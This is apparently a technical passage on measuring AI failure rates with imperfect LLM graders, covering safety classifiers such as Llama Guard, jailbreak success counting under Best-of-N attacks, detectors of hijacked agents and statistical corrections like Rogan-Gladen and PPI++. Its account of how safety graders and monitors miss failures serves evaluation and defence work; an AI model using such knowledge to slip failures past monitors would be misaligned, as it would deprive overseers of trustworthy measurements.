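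*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grader for HealthBench on 3,000 cases and obtained a macro F1 of 0.707, close to the original 0.709. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compared Llama Guard 3, a safety grader, with the consensus of human raters on 97 responses.

The table gives agreement between people wherever there is a comparable figure.

| Task and source | Grader | Sample and reference | Result | Between people |
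|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health criteria, *Does the Citation Matter?* | GPT-4.1 | 3,000 cases, individual physicians | Macro F1 0.707 | 22.5% of all HealthBench cases disputed |
| Health criteria in Japan, Hisada and colleagues | Nine model settings | 997 criteria, settled physician labels | Macro F1 0.795 to 0.851 | Macro F1 0.756 |
| Professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues | GPT-5 | Up to 220 tasks, experts | 65.7% agreement | 70.8% |
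| Factual criteria, *MKA* | Agent-based grader | Independent human raters | 96.2% agreement | 99.8% |
| Question answering, *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* | Benchmark's grader | 99 answers, settled human grades | 92.9% agreement | 92.7% |
| Harmful help, *When Do Model Internals Help?* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 624 responses, one author | Misses 0.8%, false positives 2.3% | – |
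| Weapons and cyberattacks, Timm and colleagues | FAR.AI's grader | 600 human labels | Misses 23.6%, false positives 2.3% | – |
| Harmful help, *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* | Llama Guard 3 | 97 responses, human consensus | 94.8% agreement, kappa 0.90 | – |
| Unsafe compliance, *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185 responses, one person | Kappa 0.86 | – |

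These rows can't be used to rank the graders, because the samples, criteria and reference labels differ. The two graders with full error rates have the same false positive rate, but one misses about thirty times as large a share of failures as the other. The lower miss rate was measured on two well-known types of attack, using one person's reading of the criterion, so it may not hold for specialist subjects such as biology.

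More reasoning or a higher price didn't guarantee a better grader either. In the Japanese study, the open model Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.851 without extended reasoning and 0.820 to 0.825 with it. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.846 at about a seventh of the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 0.850. When the best grader was run three times, any two runs agreed on 92% to 94% of verdicts.

### Labelling only what the grader flags

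When failures are rare, a random sample contains few of them, so testers often have people review only the flagged outputs. This measures the grader's precision but not its sensitivity. Suppose a grader flags 97 of 1,000 outputs and reviewers confirm 40 of them as failures, so its precision is 41%. Its sensitivity is 80% if the other 903 outputs contain 10 failures but 29% if they contain 100, and testers cannot tell which from the flagged outputs alone.

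Medical researchers call this verification bias, because the test result determines which cases are properly checked. It can also affect samples that include passed outputs. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked a GPT-4o-mini grader by having people label 100 responses it had flagged and 100 it had passed.

| | Harmful according to people | Safe according to people |
|---|---|---|
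| Flagged by the grader | 99 | 1 |
| Passed by the grader | 13 | 87 |

Agreement is 93%, and sensitivity in this sample is 99/112, or 88%. But half the sample consists of flagged responses, and in a real test the share may be much lower. If a is the precision and b the share of passed outputs that are failures, the sensitivity in a set with flagged rate p is

s = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

If the grader flagged 10% of 1,000 responses, 99 of the 100 flagged responses would be harmful, as would 117 of the 900 it passed. It would therefore catch 99 of the 216 harmful responses, a sensitivity of 46%. Allowing for chance in the 13 misses gives a range of roughly 36% to 63%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* says the grader mildly underestimates harm, which is reasonable if it flags about half of all responses but not if it flags 10%.

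*MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety tests with text and other media, also chose its human-labelled sample based on the grader's verdicts. It warns that the raw agreement doesn't represent the whole set of outputs, and it also reports an adjusted figure.

Some testers use a second grader to decide which passed outputs people should read. Lee and colleagues did this with responses that Jev had confidently passed but another classifier had flagged, and people judged 13.3% of them harmful. They also gave ten of Jev's confirmed misses to other language models, including some of the most capable, and none caught more than one. This kind of review can prove that the first grader misses failures, but it finds only those that the second one notices, so people must also label a random sample of all the outputs that the first grader passed to estimate its sensitivity.

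## How grader errors distort a measured failure rate

A tester who knows how often a grader errs can work out how those errors will change the measured failure rate. False alarms raise the rate and missed failures lower it. Which effect is larger depends on the grader's error rates and on how common failures are.

### The flagged rate

Flagged outputs come from two groups. A share θ of all outputs are failures, and the grader flags a share s of them. The other outputs, a share 1 − θ, are acceptable, and the grader wrongly flags a share f of them. The flagged rate is therefore

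p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

The grader in the earlier example had a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 6%, and 5% of the outputs were failures. It would be expected to flag 4% of all outputs correctly (80% of 5%) and 5.7% incorrectly (6% of 95%), giving a measured failure rate of 9.7%.

The naive estimate reports p as if it were θ. Its error is

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

The first term is the share of outputs that are false alarms, and the second is the share that are missed failures. The two cancel when

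θ = f / (f + 1 − s)

For this grader, that is 0.06/0.26, or about 23%. The naive estimate is too high below this failure rate and too low above it.

| True failure rate | Flagged rate | Flags that are real failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6.1% | 1% |
| 1% | 6.7% | 12% |
| 5% | 9.7% | 41% |
| 23% | 23% | 80% |
| 50% | 43% | 93% |
| 80% | 65% | 98% |

A failure rate of 23% doesn't make the grader any more accurate. In 1,000 outputs, it misses about 46 failures and wrongly flags about 46 acceptable outputs, so the total is right only because the errors happen to cancel.

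The failure rate at which a grader's errors cancel out varies widely between graders. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a grader that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, whose errors cancel at a failure rate of 25%. FAR.AI's grader and the DeepSeek grader in *When Do Model Internals Help?* have the same false positive rate, but FAR.AI's misses far more failures, so its errors cancel at about 9%, while the DeepSeek grader's cancel at 74%.

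Grader errors also shrink the measured differences between systems. Rearranging the equation gives p = f + (s − f)θ, where s − f is Youden's J. For the grader with s = 80% and f = 6%, J is 0.74. If a developer halves the failure rate from 10% to 5%, the flagged rate falls only from 13.4% to 9.7%. A tester who knows s and f can solve the equation for θ, which is the basis of the usual correction.

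### When failures are rare

A better grader might have a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. If the system fails once in 1,000 outputs, then among 100,000 outputs this grader flags 90 of the 100 failures and 999 of the 99,900 acceptable outputs. The flagged rate is 1.09%, almost eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged outputs are failures.

Nearly all of that 1.09% comes from false alarms. If the developer fixed every failure, the flagged rate would still be 1%. A grader that caught every failure would make the naive estimate slightly worse, at 1.10%. Cutting the false positive rate f to 0.1% would instead lower the flagged rate to 0.19%, and almost half of the flags would be real. For most flags to be real, f must be below roughly sθ, which is 0.09% here.

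MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, had this problem with 21 graders that each look for one kind of failure, such as a factual error or excessive praise. Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that the graders raised 4,002 flags on 2,482 synthetic test cases, and that 24 of those flags identified real failures. Every grader judged every case, which produced about 52,000 verdicts. Of these, 7.7% were flags and about 0.05% were confirmed failures.

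The team then rewrote many of the criteria to require a clear violation and chose the best model for each grader. For 16 of the 21 graders, it also ran the same model three to five times and raised a flag only if every run found a failure. The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 were real failures. False alarms fell from 7.6% of verdicts to 0.09%, which explains most of the rise in precision from 0.6% to 49%.

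The gain may be smaller on new cases, because the team adjusted the graders on the same cases it used to measure them. The two audits also differed, since people checked all 88 later flags but fixed rules dismissed some of the original 4,002. Requiring every run to agree can lower sensitivity. If each run catches 90% of failures and the runs err independently, all three catch a given failure only 73% of the time.

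The flagged rate may also change because the grader changed, rather than the system. When a vendor upgraded the model behind MagicSchool's factual accuracy grader, the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The team had to investigate before it could conclude that the replies had not worsened.

The false positive rate also depends on which acceptable outputs are in the test. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for agents under an attacker's control. One detector wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs, 21.8% of runs in which an attack had failed, and 38.7% of harmless runs chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. A test with more borderline cases would produce more flags even if the share of real failures stayed the same.

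That detector had an AUROC of 0.879, so it usually gave a hijacked run a higher score than a harmless one. But when 2% of runs were attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were real, and if 0.1% of runs were attacks, the calculated share would be 0.4%. AUROC doesn't reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common attacks are.

### Narrower intervals around the wrong number

Grading more outputs doesn't remove the error. The usual confidence interval gets narrower as the sample grows, but its centre stays near the flagged rate. These are the intervals for the system that fails once in 1,000 outputs, if the grader flags exactly the expected 1.09%:

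| Outputs graded | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45% to 1.73% |
| 10,000 | 0.89% to 1.29% |
| 100,000 | 1.02% to 1.15% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.07% to 1.11% |

None of these intervals contains the true rate of 0.1%. A small sample can produce an interval that contains the true rate, but only because the interval is so wide. In the earlier example with 5% failures and a 9.7% flagged rate, 100 outputs would give an interval of 3.9% to 15.5%, which includes 5%.

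Lee and colleagues checked this with their 70% and 10% grader by simulating 10,000 tests of 1,000 outputs at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. The naive 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values, presumably those close to 25%, where this grader's errors cancel.

### Counting a series as a failure if any output is flagged

Testers who simulate a determined attacker often make many attempts at the same harmful request. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), standard evaluations count the attack as successful if the grader flags any of the outputs. This definition is reasonable, since an attacker may need only one harmful answer, but it also gives the grader many chances to raise a false alarm.

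If all N outputs are acceptable and the grader's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

| Acceptable outputs in the series | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

With a false positive rate of 1%, a model that refuses all 100 attempts would appear to fail 63% of the time. To keep that figure below 5%, the grader must wrongly flag no more than about one acceptable output in 2,000. Some attacks use far more attempts, such as Best-of-N, which randomly changes the characters in a request and can make up to 10,000. With that many attempts, even a false positive rate of 0.01% produces at least one false flag 63% of the time.

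False flags can also distort comparisons between attacks. An attack that makes 1,000 attempts will collect more false flags than one that makes ten, even if neither gets a harmful answer. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest afterwards.

A grader's errors on similar outputs are unlikely to be independent. At the opposite extreme from independence, a grader might wrongly flag every reply to 1% of requests and no others. Its false positive rate would still be 1%, but only 1% of the series would contain a false flag, however long they were. Real graders probably fall between these extremes, so a tester can't calculate the effect from the false positive rate alone. The tester can avoid this calculation by having people check the flagged outputs in each series and counting the series as a failure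 only if they confirm at least one flag.

### When the grader finds no failures

Missed failures matter most when a test finds none at all, because the rule of three, with its upper limit of 3/n, assumes an oracle that misses nothing. If the grader catches a share s, the chance that an output is a failure and the grader flags it is sθ. The 95% upper limit is then the value of θ for which

(1 − sθ)ⁿ = 0.05

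The same approximation gives nsθ ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/(ns). With a sensitivity of 80%, 3,000 clean outputs support a limit of 0.125% instead of 0.1%, and the tester needs 3,750 clean outputs to reach 0.1%.

Higher confidence requires more outputs. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a system that handles 4,602 demands without failure, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence if the oracle is perfect and the tests represent real use. With an oracle that catches 80% of failures, the same claim would require about 5,750 demands.

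A grader that raises false alarms will rarely pass 3,000 outputs without flagging any. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 30 of them even if all were acceptable. The tester can still apply the same limit if people check the flagged outputs and find no real failures, assuming they make no mistakes.

If the grader's sensitivity s is known, a low value only increases the number of outputs that must be tested. A grader that catches one failure in ten needs ten times as many outputs as a perfect one, but it can still support any limit on the failure rate at any level of confidence.

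### When the sensitivity is uncertain

Uncertainty about how many failures the oracle catches can limit a tester's confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight studied this problem for ordinary software in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, a 1992 technical report published as a journal article in 1994. They found that testers may still be able to support a very low limit, but can't necessarily raise their confidence in it as far as they want without very strong assumptions about detection. They thought such assumptions unlikely to hold in practice, and concluded that this kind of testing is probably useful only where very high confidence isn't required.

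Uncertainty about a grader's sensitivity lowers the confidence a tester can claim for a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a tester is 95% confident that the grader's sensitivity is at least 75%, and the grader finds no failures in 4,000 outputs. The formula then gives an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. That limit could be wrong because the sensitivity is below 75% or because the clean run was luck. With a 5% allowance for each error, the tester can claim at least 90% confidence in the limit.

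With 40,000 clean outputs, the tester can claim a limit of 0.01% at the same confidence. The tester could instead keep the limit at 0.1% and use extra outputs to reduce the allowance for luck. About 6,100 clean outputs reduce that allowance to 1%, which gives an overall confidence of 94%, and about 9,200 reduce it to 0.1%, which gives 94.9%. This argument can't give more than 95% confidence, because more clean outputs don't reduce the 5% doubt about the grader.

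More human labels can reduce that doubt, but only for the kinds of failure in the labelled sample. A sensitivity of 90% may mean that the grader has a 90% chance of catching any failure, or that it always catches nine common kinds of failure and never catches a tenth kind. If a new system fails only in the tenth way, the grader's sensitivity on that system is zero, and running more tests will not reveal any failures.

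To see what this does to confidence, imagine a system that has an even chance of being perfect. Otherwise it fails in 1% of outputs, always in the same way. There is a 90% chance that the grader catches 80% of these failures and a 10% chance that it never catches any. It raises no false alarms. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives these results after a clean run:

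| Clean outputs | Probability that the system is perfect | Probability that the grader can't see the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 100 | 67% | 13% |
| 300 | 85% | 17% |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 90.9% | 18.2% |

The first 1,000 clean outputs nearly rule out a faulty system with a working grader, because that combination would almost certainly have produced a flag. The remaining possibilities are a perfect system and a faulty system whose failures the grader can't detect. Both always produce a clean run, so another 999,000 clean outputs can't help the tester tell them apart. The clean run also makes the tester more suspicious of the grader.

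A long run of tests with no reported failures can reduce confidence in the system. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a tester who doubts both the specification and the oracle. They cautiously assumed that an incorrect oracle never reports a failure. In one example, the tester begins 99.6% confident that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. After 17,921 tests without a reported failure, that confidence falls to 66.8%.

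The tester in this example expected even a sound system to fail about seven times in that many tests, so seeing no failures raises the probability of a broken oracle from 0.6% to 47%. The tester also believes that an incorrect oracle often comes with an incorrect specification, in which case the system would fail frequently. Littlewood and Wright searched numerically for cases like this, so the example shows that the effect is possible but not that it is common. In their more ordinary examples, testing reduces doubt at first and then has almost no further effect.

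Other evidence has to rule out these alternative explanations. Besides a faulty oracle, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists the possibilities that the inputs were all easy or that the method of generating them missed the ones that cause failures. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, suggest reviewing the oracle directly and checking whether the specification is clear enough to test against.

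Testers can also give a grader known failures and see whether it flags them. MagicSchool's team did this with 570 synthetic cases of severe failure, and the revised graders caught all of them. But some graders had as few as 12 cases, and catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 73.5%. The team also made every case unambiguous, so the test gives little evidence of how well the graders catch borderline failures, and even less of how well they catch kinds of failure that nobody thought to include.

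## Correcting the failure rate with a human-labelled sample

A tester can measure a grader's sensitivity and false positive rate on human-labelled outputs, then use these two rates to correct the share of outputs the grader flags as failures. The corrected failure rate is right or nearly right on average, but its confidence interval is wider than the uncorrected rate's. When failures are rare, the interval can be so wide that the human labels alone would have given a better estimate.

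### Solving for the failure rate

The flagged rate is p = f + Jθ, where θ is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures the grader flags, f is the share of acceptable outputs it flags, and J is Youden's J (s − f). J is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information, and negative for one that flags a larger share of acceptable outputs than of failures.

Solving the equation for θ gives

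θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this estimate in 1978 to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Subtracting f removes the flags that the grader would raise even if every output were acceptable. Dividing by J then reverses the shrinkage that grader errors cause.

Suppose a grader flags 700 of 10,000 outputs, so p is 7%. In a separate calibration sample that people labelled, the grader flagged 10 of 200 acceptable outputs (f = 5%) and 45 of 50 failures (s = 90%), so J = s − f = 0.85. The corrected failure rate is (0.07 − 0.05)/0.85, or 2.4%, about a third of the flagged rate.

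If the grader had flagged only 400 outputs, the formula would have given a failure rate of −1.2%. A negative result means that the grader raised fewer flags than its measured false positive rate alone would predict. Testers normally report it as zero, but some outputs may still have failed.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

The naive 95% interval for this example is about 6.5% to 7.5%. An interval for the corrected rate must also allow for chance variation in the two estimated error rates.

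The delta method, a standard approximation, finds how much the estimate moves when each input changes slightly. If p rises by a small amount, θ rises by 1/J times that amount. If f rises, θ falls by (1 − θ)/J times as much, and if s rises, θ falls by θ/J times as much. Squaring these factors, multiplying each by the variance of its input and adding the results gives

Var(θ) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

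Here n is the number of graded test outputs, m₀ the number of labelled acceptable outputs and m₁ the number of labelled failures. The three terms in the example differ greatly in size.

| Source of uncertainty | Term | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 graded test outputs | 0.0000065 | 3% |
| 200 labelled acceptable outputs | 0.0002265 | 97% |
| 50 labelled failures | 0.0000010 | under 1% |

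Dividing the square root of the sum by J gives 0.018. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 3.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from 0 (the formula gives −1.2%) to about 5.9%. The interval reaches zero because 10 flags among 200 acceptable outputs are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from 2% to 8%, and a rate of 7% would account for every flag in the test.

Grading more outputs would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would still be 3.5 points. If people instead labelled 2,000 acceptable outputs and the grader again flagged 5% of them, the interval would shrink to between 1.1% and 3.6%.

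### A better interval and a rule for allocating labels

The simple interval can be unreliable when the labelled groups are small. For example, if a grader catches all 12 labelled failures, s(1 − s) is zero, so the interval includes no uncertainty about the sensitivity. Lee and colleagues recommend an adjusted interval, which adds two imaginary outputs to each labelled group, one flagged and one passed. In the earlier example, f becomes 11/202 and s becomes 46/52. The adjustment also adds 3.84 (1.96²) imaginary outputs to the test set, half of them flagged.

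The tester recalculates θ from these adjusted values and then shifts the centre of the interval by

d = 2 × 1.96² × [θ s(1 − s)/(m₁ + 2) − (1 − θ) f(1 − f)/(m₀ + 2)]

In the example, the adjusted estimate is 1.9%, the shift is −0.2 points and the margin is 3.8 points, so the interval is 0 to 5.5%. In simulations with 1,000 graded outputs and 200 labels, Lee and colleagues found that intervals calculated this way contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, whatever that rate was.

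They also derive a rule for dividing a fixed number of labels between failures and acceptable outputs. It makes the interval approximately as short as possible for a grader with small error rates:

m₁ ≈ m₀ × p/(1 − p) × √((1 − s)/f)

The tester begins with a pilot of perhaps ten labels of each kind, estimates s and f from them, and uses the rule to divide the rest. In the example, the rule assigns about 24 of 250 labels to failures and 226 to acceptable outputs, which gives a margin of 3.3 points, compared with 4.4 for an equal split. When failures are rare, most labels should go to acceptable outputs, because the false positive rate causes most of the uncertainty.

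Following the rule can be difficult because testers don't know which outputs are failures until people label them. At a failure rate of 2.4%, people would have to label about 1,000 randomly chosen outputs to find 24 failures. Testers can instead collect failures from earlier tests or produce them deliberately. The Rogan-Gladen estimate allows this because testers measure s only among failures and f only among acceptable outputs, so the proportion of failures in the labelled sample doesn't matter. But the grader must catch the collected failures at the same rate as those in the test.

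### Correcting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a general method from 2023, doesn't estimate s and f at all. It measures how far the grader's flagged rate differs from the human failure rate in a labelled sample, and subtracts that difference from the flagged rate in the test:

θ = p − (p_L − y_L)

Here p_L is the flagged rate in the labelled sample and y_L is the share of that sample that people called failures.

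Suppose people label 250 outputs drawn at random from the same distribution as the 10,000 graded ones, with these results:

| | Failure | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader flags it | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| Grader passes it | 1 | 232 | 233 |
| Total | 6 | 244 | 250 |

The grader flagged 6.8% of the sample and people called 2.4% of it failures, so the grader's rate was 4.4 percentage points too high. Subtracting this from 7% gives a failure rate of 2.6%.

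PPI can be less precise than ignoring the grader. Its uncertainty depends on how much the difference between verdict and label varies from one output to the next, and a grader with many false alarms makes that difference vary more than the labels themselves. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) addressed this problem in *PPI++* by adding a weight, λ:

θ = y_L + λ(p − p_L)

With λ = 0, the estimate uses the human labels alone, and with λ = 1 it is ordinary PPI. A value in between makes a partial adjustment. If the labelled sample happens to contain fewer flagged outputs than the test does, it probably contains slightly fewer failures too, so the method raises the estimate a little. The best weight is

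λ = Cov(y, v) / [(1 + m/n) Var(v)]

where y is the human label and v the verdict (both 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise), and m is the number of labelled outputs. Here λ is about 0.28. The table compares the methods on the same 250 labels. With only six failures, the intervals are rough, but their relative widths are informative.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.4% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
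| Rogan-Gladen | 2.7% | 0 to 6.2% |
| PPI | 2.6% | 0 to 5.4% |
| PPI++ | 2.5% | 0.8% to 4.1% |

Only PPI++ improves on using the human labels alone, and the gain is equivalent to about 70 more labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues say that PPI++ is essentially never worse than using the labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (2025) questions this for small samples. PPI++ relies heavily on the labelled sample however many outputs the grader judges, and it must also estimate λ from that sample.

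### The most efficient estimate

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked which method gives the smallest variance in large samples, in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Their efficient estimator replaces each verdict with the share of such verdicts that turn out to be failures. If a is the precision and b is the share of passed outputs that are failures, then

θ = pa + (1 − p)b

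where p is now the flagged rate across all 10,250 outputs. In the example, a is 5/17 and b is 1/233, so the estimate is 2.5%, the same as PPI++ gives.

Chen and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no verdicts, the efficient estimator and PPI++ with the best λ have the same variance in large samples. Ordinary PPI has a larger variance, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate has the largest. If the grader gives scores on a scale, the efficient estimator can have a lower variance than PPI++ because it can estimate the average human label separately for each score.

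In simulations with graders that were right 60% to 80% of the time, the efficient estimator and PPI++ typically gave intervals 35% to 55% narrower than ordinary PPI. With the weakest graders, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the efficient estimator and PPI++.

The team then tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two model replies. For each of three pairs of models, they labelled a random 10% of the comparisons, which came to between 41 and 49 labels. The 90% intervals from PPI++ and the efficient estimator were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan-Gladen. But an interval from the human labels alone would be only about 24 to 26 points wide, so the graders, which had J values between 0.14 and 0.46, seem to have added no useful precision.

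PPI, PPI++ and the efficient estimator all require the labelled outputs to be a random sample from the distribution under test. The earlier calibration sample of 50 failures and 200 acceptable outputs breaks this condition, because 20% of its outputs are failures. With that sample, PPI would give a failure rate of 5.0% and PPI++ would give 8.4%, while Rogan-Gladen gives 2.4%.

Lee and colleagues confirmed the difference in a simulation where failures made up half the test outputs and between 25% and 75% of the calibration sample. PPI was biased whenever the two shares differed, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate was not. PPI++ is therefore the better choice for a tester with a random sample, while a tester with a specially collected set of failures needs Rogan-Gladen.

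### Limiting the grader's error rates

Maximum likelihood is another route to the efficient estimate. It chooses the values of θ, s and f that make the observed counts most probable. For the 250 labelled and 10,000 graded outputs, it maximizes

5 ln(θs) + ln(θ(1 − s)) + 12 ln((1 − θ)f) + 232 ln((1 − θ)(1 − f)) + 700 ln p + 9,300 ln(1 − p)

where p = sθ + f(1 − θ). The first four terms come from the four cells of the labelled sample, and the last two from the outputs that only the grader judged.

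With few labels, the best fit can include implausible error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts s and f to plausible ranges. These are 75% Bayesian intervals calculated from the labelled sample, starting from the assumption that every error rate is equally likely. In the example, s would have to lie between about 57% and 91%, and f between about 4% and 7%. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate.

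Shen and colleagues tested this on toxic comments and on replies that might be unsafe. They compared methods by mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. The constrained method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and the efficient estimator, roughly what 10% more labels would achieve. A second version groups outputs by the grader's confidence and estimates separate error rates for each group. It reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative, equivalent to about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

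The method accepts some bias in exchange for less random error, so it depends on the ranges containing the true rates or coming close. Shen and colleagues analysed the case where the tester fixes s and f at slightly wrong values. The bias doesn't shrink with more data, so the unconstrained method eventually becomes more accurate. An error in f causes (1 − θ)/θ times as much bias as an equal error in s, or about 40 times as much at a failure rate of 2.4%. Their theory doesn't cover ranges estimated from the same labels, so the evidence for the method in that form is experimental.

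### When the correction does harm

The Rogan-Gladen variance has J² in its denominator, so a weak grader makes the corrected estimate very imprecise. These are the margins for a system that fails 10% of the time, with 10,000 graded outputs and the same 200 acceptable and 50 failed outputs for calibration:

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | J | Flagged rate | 95% margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
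| 95% | 5% | 0.9 | 14% | ± 3 points |
| 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 26% | ± 9 points |
| 65% | 35% | 0.3 | 38% | ± 21 points |
| 55% | 45% | 0.1 | 46% | ± 64 points |

In the last row, the naive estimate is badly wrong, but the corrected one says almost nothing about the failure rate.

A corrected estimate can also be further from the truth than the naive one. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that Greiner showed this for medical tests in 2003. This is clearest when the grader's errors cancel, as they do for the earlier grader with a J of 0.74 when the failure rate is 23%. With 10,000 graded outputs, the naive estimate would typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points, and correcting it with 250 labels would raise the typical error to about 2.5 points. But the tester can't know that the errors cancel without measuring them, so this isn't a reason to trust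 naive estimates.

Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval before relying on any correction. When Mistral Large graded one system's answers to biology questions, its J was 0.09, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Because the interval includes zero, the grader may have done no better than chance. On the same system's mathematics answers, its J was 0.40. PPI++ works better with weak graders because it can reduce λ towards zero, but Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution when J is low.

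The corrected estimate must also be compared with an estimate from the same human labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected (Rogan-Gladen) estimate has the smaller variance, assuming that outputs are chosen at random for labelling and that the number of graded outputs is unlimited. Under their condition, a grader with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% helps only if the failure rate is between about 8% and 87%. None of the seven graders they examined met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although one did on another benchmark.

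Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found a similar trade-off in social science, where researchers use language models to label texts and then test for differences between groups. *Large Language Model Hacking* covers 2,361 hypotheses and 21 ways of reducing errors. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the tests found a nonexistent difference about 10% of the time. Adding model labels without correction raised this to 30–40%. Statistical corrections reduced false findings to the intended level, but the share of real differences that the tests missed rose by up to 60 percentage points.

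### How many labels a grader can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a limit on what any such correction can achieve, in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. They show that no unbiased method can have a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best λ. Even with unlimited graded outputs, a set of human labels can then be worth at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

times as many labels without a grader, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. They then prove that ρ² is at most one half if the grader is wrong at least as often as the evaluated system fails. In that case, the grader can at most halve the number of human labels needed.

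The theorem has several conditions:

- The human labels and the grader's verdicts are both yes-or-no.
- The grader's overall error rate is at least θ and no more than 50%.
- The labelled outputs are a random sample, and the method learns about the grader's errors only from them.
- The estimate is unbiased, and the method treats the grader as a black box, without modelling how its errors depend on the prompt.

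Dorner and colleagues describe the second condition as a grader no more capable than the system it evaluates. This description fits a quiz, where the grader answers the same questions as the system. In safety tests, a capable grader can also meet the condition because failures are rare. The DeepSeek grader described earlier is accurate, but its false positive rate of 2.3% means it is wrong more often than any system that fails less than about 2.3% of the time, so the limit applies to those systems.

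The correlation can be calculated from quantities already defined:

ρ² = J(a − b)

When few passed outputs are failures, b is close to zero and ρ² is roughly J times the precision. In the example with 250 random labels, only 5 of the 17 flagged outputs were failures and ρ² is 0.23, so using the grader could reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at most 1.29. At the same failure rate, a grader that caught every failure would need a false positive rate below about 0.27% to reduce that number tenfold.

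Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader can agree with people at any rate from 50% to just below 100% and still save no human labels. In experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot conversations, graders could not halve the number of labels needed, except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but it was still less than half when the evaluated model was better than the grader.

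A grader can save more labels if grading is much easier than the task. If the grader makes half as many errors as the system, the limit rises from two to four. It can also save more if the tester already knows its error rates. By a formula from Shen and colleagues, knowing s and f exactly in the example would make the 250 random labels as informative as about 2,500. A tester can reuse error rates measured on another model only if the grader errs equally often on both.

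## Testing whether a failure rate is below a limit

A developer deciding whether to release a system may need only evidence that its failure rate θ is below some limit L, not the exact rate. Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that θ is at or above L, and the tester passes the system only if the results would be unlikely if that were true.

The test can pass an unsafe system or hold back a safe one, but it limits only the chance of the first error, usually to 5%. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* (Heisey, Jennelle and colleagues, 2014) sets up the test in the same way for deer herds, putting the burden of proof on the claim that a herd is free of disease. A small test will often hold back a safe system, so a system that doesn't pass isn't necessarily unsafe.

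The test is equivalent to calculating a 95% upper limit on the failure rate and passing the system if that limit is below L. The rule of three is the simplest case.

### The noisy test step by step

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for testers with many graded outputs and a few human labels. In its main illustration, the limit is 25%, and the tester has 100 human labels and 10,000 graded outputs. Suppose 20 of the 100 labelled outputs are failures, and the grader flags 19 of them along with 4 of the 80 acceptable outputs.

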